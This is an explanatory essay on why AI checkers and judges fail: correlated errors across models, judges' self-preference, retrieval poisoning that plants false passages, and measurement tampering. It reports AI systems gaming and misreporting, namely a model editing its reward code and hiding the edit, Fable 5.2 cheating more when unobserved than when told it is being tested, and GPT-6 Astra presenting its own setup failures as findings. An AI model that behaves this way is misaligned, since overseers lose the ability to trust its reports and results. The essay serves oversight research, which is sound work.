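The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Some students had misunderstood the geometry in the same way. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student handled only one of these cases. This caused one program to fail on 231 tests and another to fail on 37 of the same tests.

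Comparing one program's outputs with a second program's would still have exposed at least 98% of the first program's failures. According to the published counts, a program chosen at random failed on an average of 702 tests in a million, while two chosen at random both failed on about 13. But the two failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right on every test, though few projects could afford to write 27 versions.

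Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Interest has since revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. How much the extra versions help depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

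### Language models that share wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a test of 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some questions have one tempting wrong answer that would fool people too, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer will still miss the error.

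Using a model from a different company made only a small difference. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Agreement was more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a comparison of 130 models. Both studies tested models that are now old, but neither result gives a reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

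These shared errors distort the results when one model grades another without an answer key, because the judge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

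All nine judges also gave higher scores to models from other families that made mistakes similar to their own, although that example could still reflect a preference for models from the same family. The link remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. They describe it as a correlation because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

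### Nine judges

Asking more models barely improved accuracy in one experiment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

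Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the models' low figure. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and expected accuracy, even with access to the right answers.

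Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so they were still better evidence than a split vote. But all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a judge that differs from the majority on those pairs hasn't necessarily misread the sentences.

### What a different model can catch

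Choosing a checker from another model family did little to reduce how often both models accepted the same false claim in one experiment. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

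The theory above explains why the gain was so small. Each model accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so two models would both have accepted about one in twenty even if their errors had been uncorrelated. Shared acceptances varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a supervisor would usually gain more from a more accurate checker than from one whose main advantage is that it comes from a different maker.

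Using a checker from a different model family helped more in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* by Gorbett and Jana (2026). One model wrote an answer, and the researchers used a second model to measure how unexpected each word was. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model from another family worked well as a checker even if it was no larger than the model it checked. One such pair scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

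On open trivia questions, models were worse at checking models of similar accuracy, probably because neither could answer correctly. Pairs in which the checker was much more accurate averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for more evenly matched pairs. In one pair whose accuracy differed by one percentage point, the checker scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

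How the checker does its work also matters. The table compares three methods for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

| What the second model does | Knowledge questions | Trivia without a source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Reads the answer, and researchers measure its surprise | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
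| Answers the question itself, and software compares the answers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

In mathematics, where a written solution can make a wrong result look reasonable, checkers did much better when they worked out the answer separately than when they read the first model's solution. But in several of the model pairs, the checker was far better at mathematics than the model it was checking, and a supervisor overseeing the most capable system available has no stronger model to ask. All seven models were small, so the scores don't show how well today's leading models would check one another.

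### Models that prefer their own work

Models can also favour their own work when they compare it with someone else's. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, including research planning and graphic design. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. If an organisation let a model like these choose between its own draft and an employee's, the model could choose its own even if it was worse.

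Researchers disagree about how much of this preference is bias. A model that ranks its own answer first may be right, or it may be unable to distinguish the better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and compared the results with cases in which the judge's own answer wasn't among the choices. On average, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6% of the measured preference.

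But some preference remained, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found it with a stricter comparison, between each model's ranking of its own medical answer and outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. The models favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount, so replacing the judge with a related model wouldn't remove the bias.

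Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that on a task with no generated text to recognise, self-preference disappeared when the choices were unlabelled. With labels, judges raised the scores of choices marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding names is easy and prevents this labelling effect, but a judge can still favour writing or reasoning that resembles its own.

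### Sources that repeat the mistake

A checker can search for evidence instead of relying on another model's judgement, but the page the checker finds may also have been written by a model. Suppose a chatbot invents the date of a treaty and a blogger publishes it. A second chatbot searches for the treaty, finds the blog and confirms the date. Invented references can also mislead checkers, because a fake title starts to look real once several papers cite it.

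In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set AI detectors to flag 1% of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5, and the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web, but that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. How much AI-written text a checker encounters therefore depends heavily on which pages its search engine returns. Both estimates rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes, and the share of AI-written articles may well have risen since.

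False pages can do damage even when they are very rare. Many AI systems answer questions by retrieving the few passages that best match the question, so a planted passage only has to match better than others on the same subject. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of millions of texts, and the systems then gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. They tried several defences, including removing duplicate passages, and found them insufficient.

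Another defence has the model answer separately from each passage and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others. If one of ten passages is false, the other nine can outvote it. This fails if most of the passages are planted, or if all ten contain the same copied mistake.

A source that is older than an AI's claim can't have copied it. For example, a page that the Wayback Machine saved in 2019 can't have taken its facts from a chatbot in 2026. The checker should use the date the archive saved the page, because a publisher can put any date on an article. But this rule means fewer claims can be checked, because an old page may be out of date if the answer changes over time. For current facts, the checker needs a source of record, such as a court's own register instead of articles about the case.

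### Sensors that report success

An AI system can also interfere with the measurement. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and reward the AI whenever the diamond appears safe. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the AI might learn to allow this because they would still reward it. The AI might represent internally that the diamond is gone, although every image shows it in place.

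The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows. People could ask it whether the diamond is safe and reward correct answers, but they can grade those answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, an honest AI gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the camera, and people can't label those cases correctly. Adding more cameras makes tampering harder, but the problem remains if the AI can fool all of them.

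Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned a version of this problem into four sets of test cases in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each case had several measurements of whether an event had happened. The task was to separate cases in which it had happened from those in which tampering had made every measurement positive. Their methods beat simple ones on most sets but remained well short of perfect. The researchers had built the tampering into the cases, so the results don't show whether models would tamper on their own.

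In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the grading, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. Training the model not to game the easier tasks made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Keeping the reward code where the model can't write to it is a more direct remedy and would have prevented these edits.

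Write protection doesn't stop a system from exploiting what a measurement leaves out. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was asked to speed up a program. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. Even if nobody had tampered with the timer, it could give an accurate reading that left out this work. To include it, the tester would need to time the whole program from outside.

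The same post shows how a model's explanations can make an accurate check look faulty. The grading software flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating on some tasks, but the model's explanations seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader. Closer inspection showed that the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had claimed, which changed what the solution did.

Measurements can also mislead when nobody is trying to game them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the logs would have confirmed the 22%, so a reviewer needed to look at the settings as well as the results.

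### Choosing what to audit

Deeper audits of randomly chosen cases partly address all of these problems, because the system can't prepare only for the cases that someone will examine. In the diamond example, a guard could open the vault on randomly chosen days. If the camera showed a false picture on 10% of days, 30 openings would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one false picture. This works only if the AI can't tell in advance when the guard is coming and can't put the diamond back in time.

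Some models seem to behave better when they know they are being tested. Peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to say that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on an artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. But a supervisor who relied on tests labelled this way would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the label.

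Auditors with limited time can find more errors by checking the cases that look most suspicious. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted. Among the 10% it ranked as most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. On kinds of claims it hadn't seen in training, the detector's score fell from 0.82 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

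Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both that 5 is less than 8 and that 5 is more than 8 must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues counted how often two models both contradicted themselves on the same pair of claims. This gives a minimum for their shared errors, because it misses cases where both models confidently accept only the false claim. On one dataset, about 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and such contradictions could account for at most part of that.

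Random audits are therefore worth keeping alongside targeted ones. Suppose two models have accepted the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Reviewing the 100 most suspicious claims might find 40 of the false ones, while reviewing 100 at random would find about 10. Only the random sample can be used to estimate the share of all the claims that are false, which is about 10%. In both reviews, the claims need to be checked against sources rather than by a third model, which might accept the same false claims as the first two.
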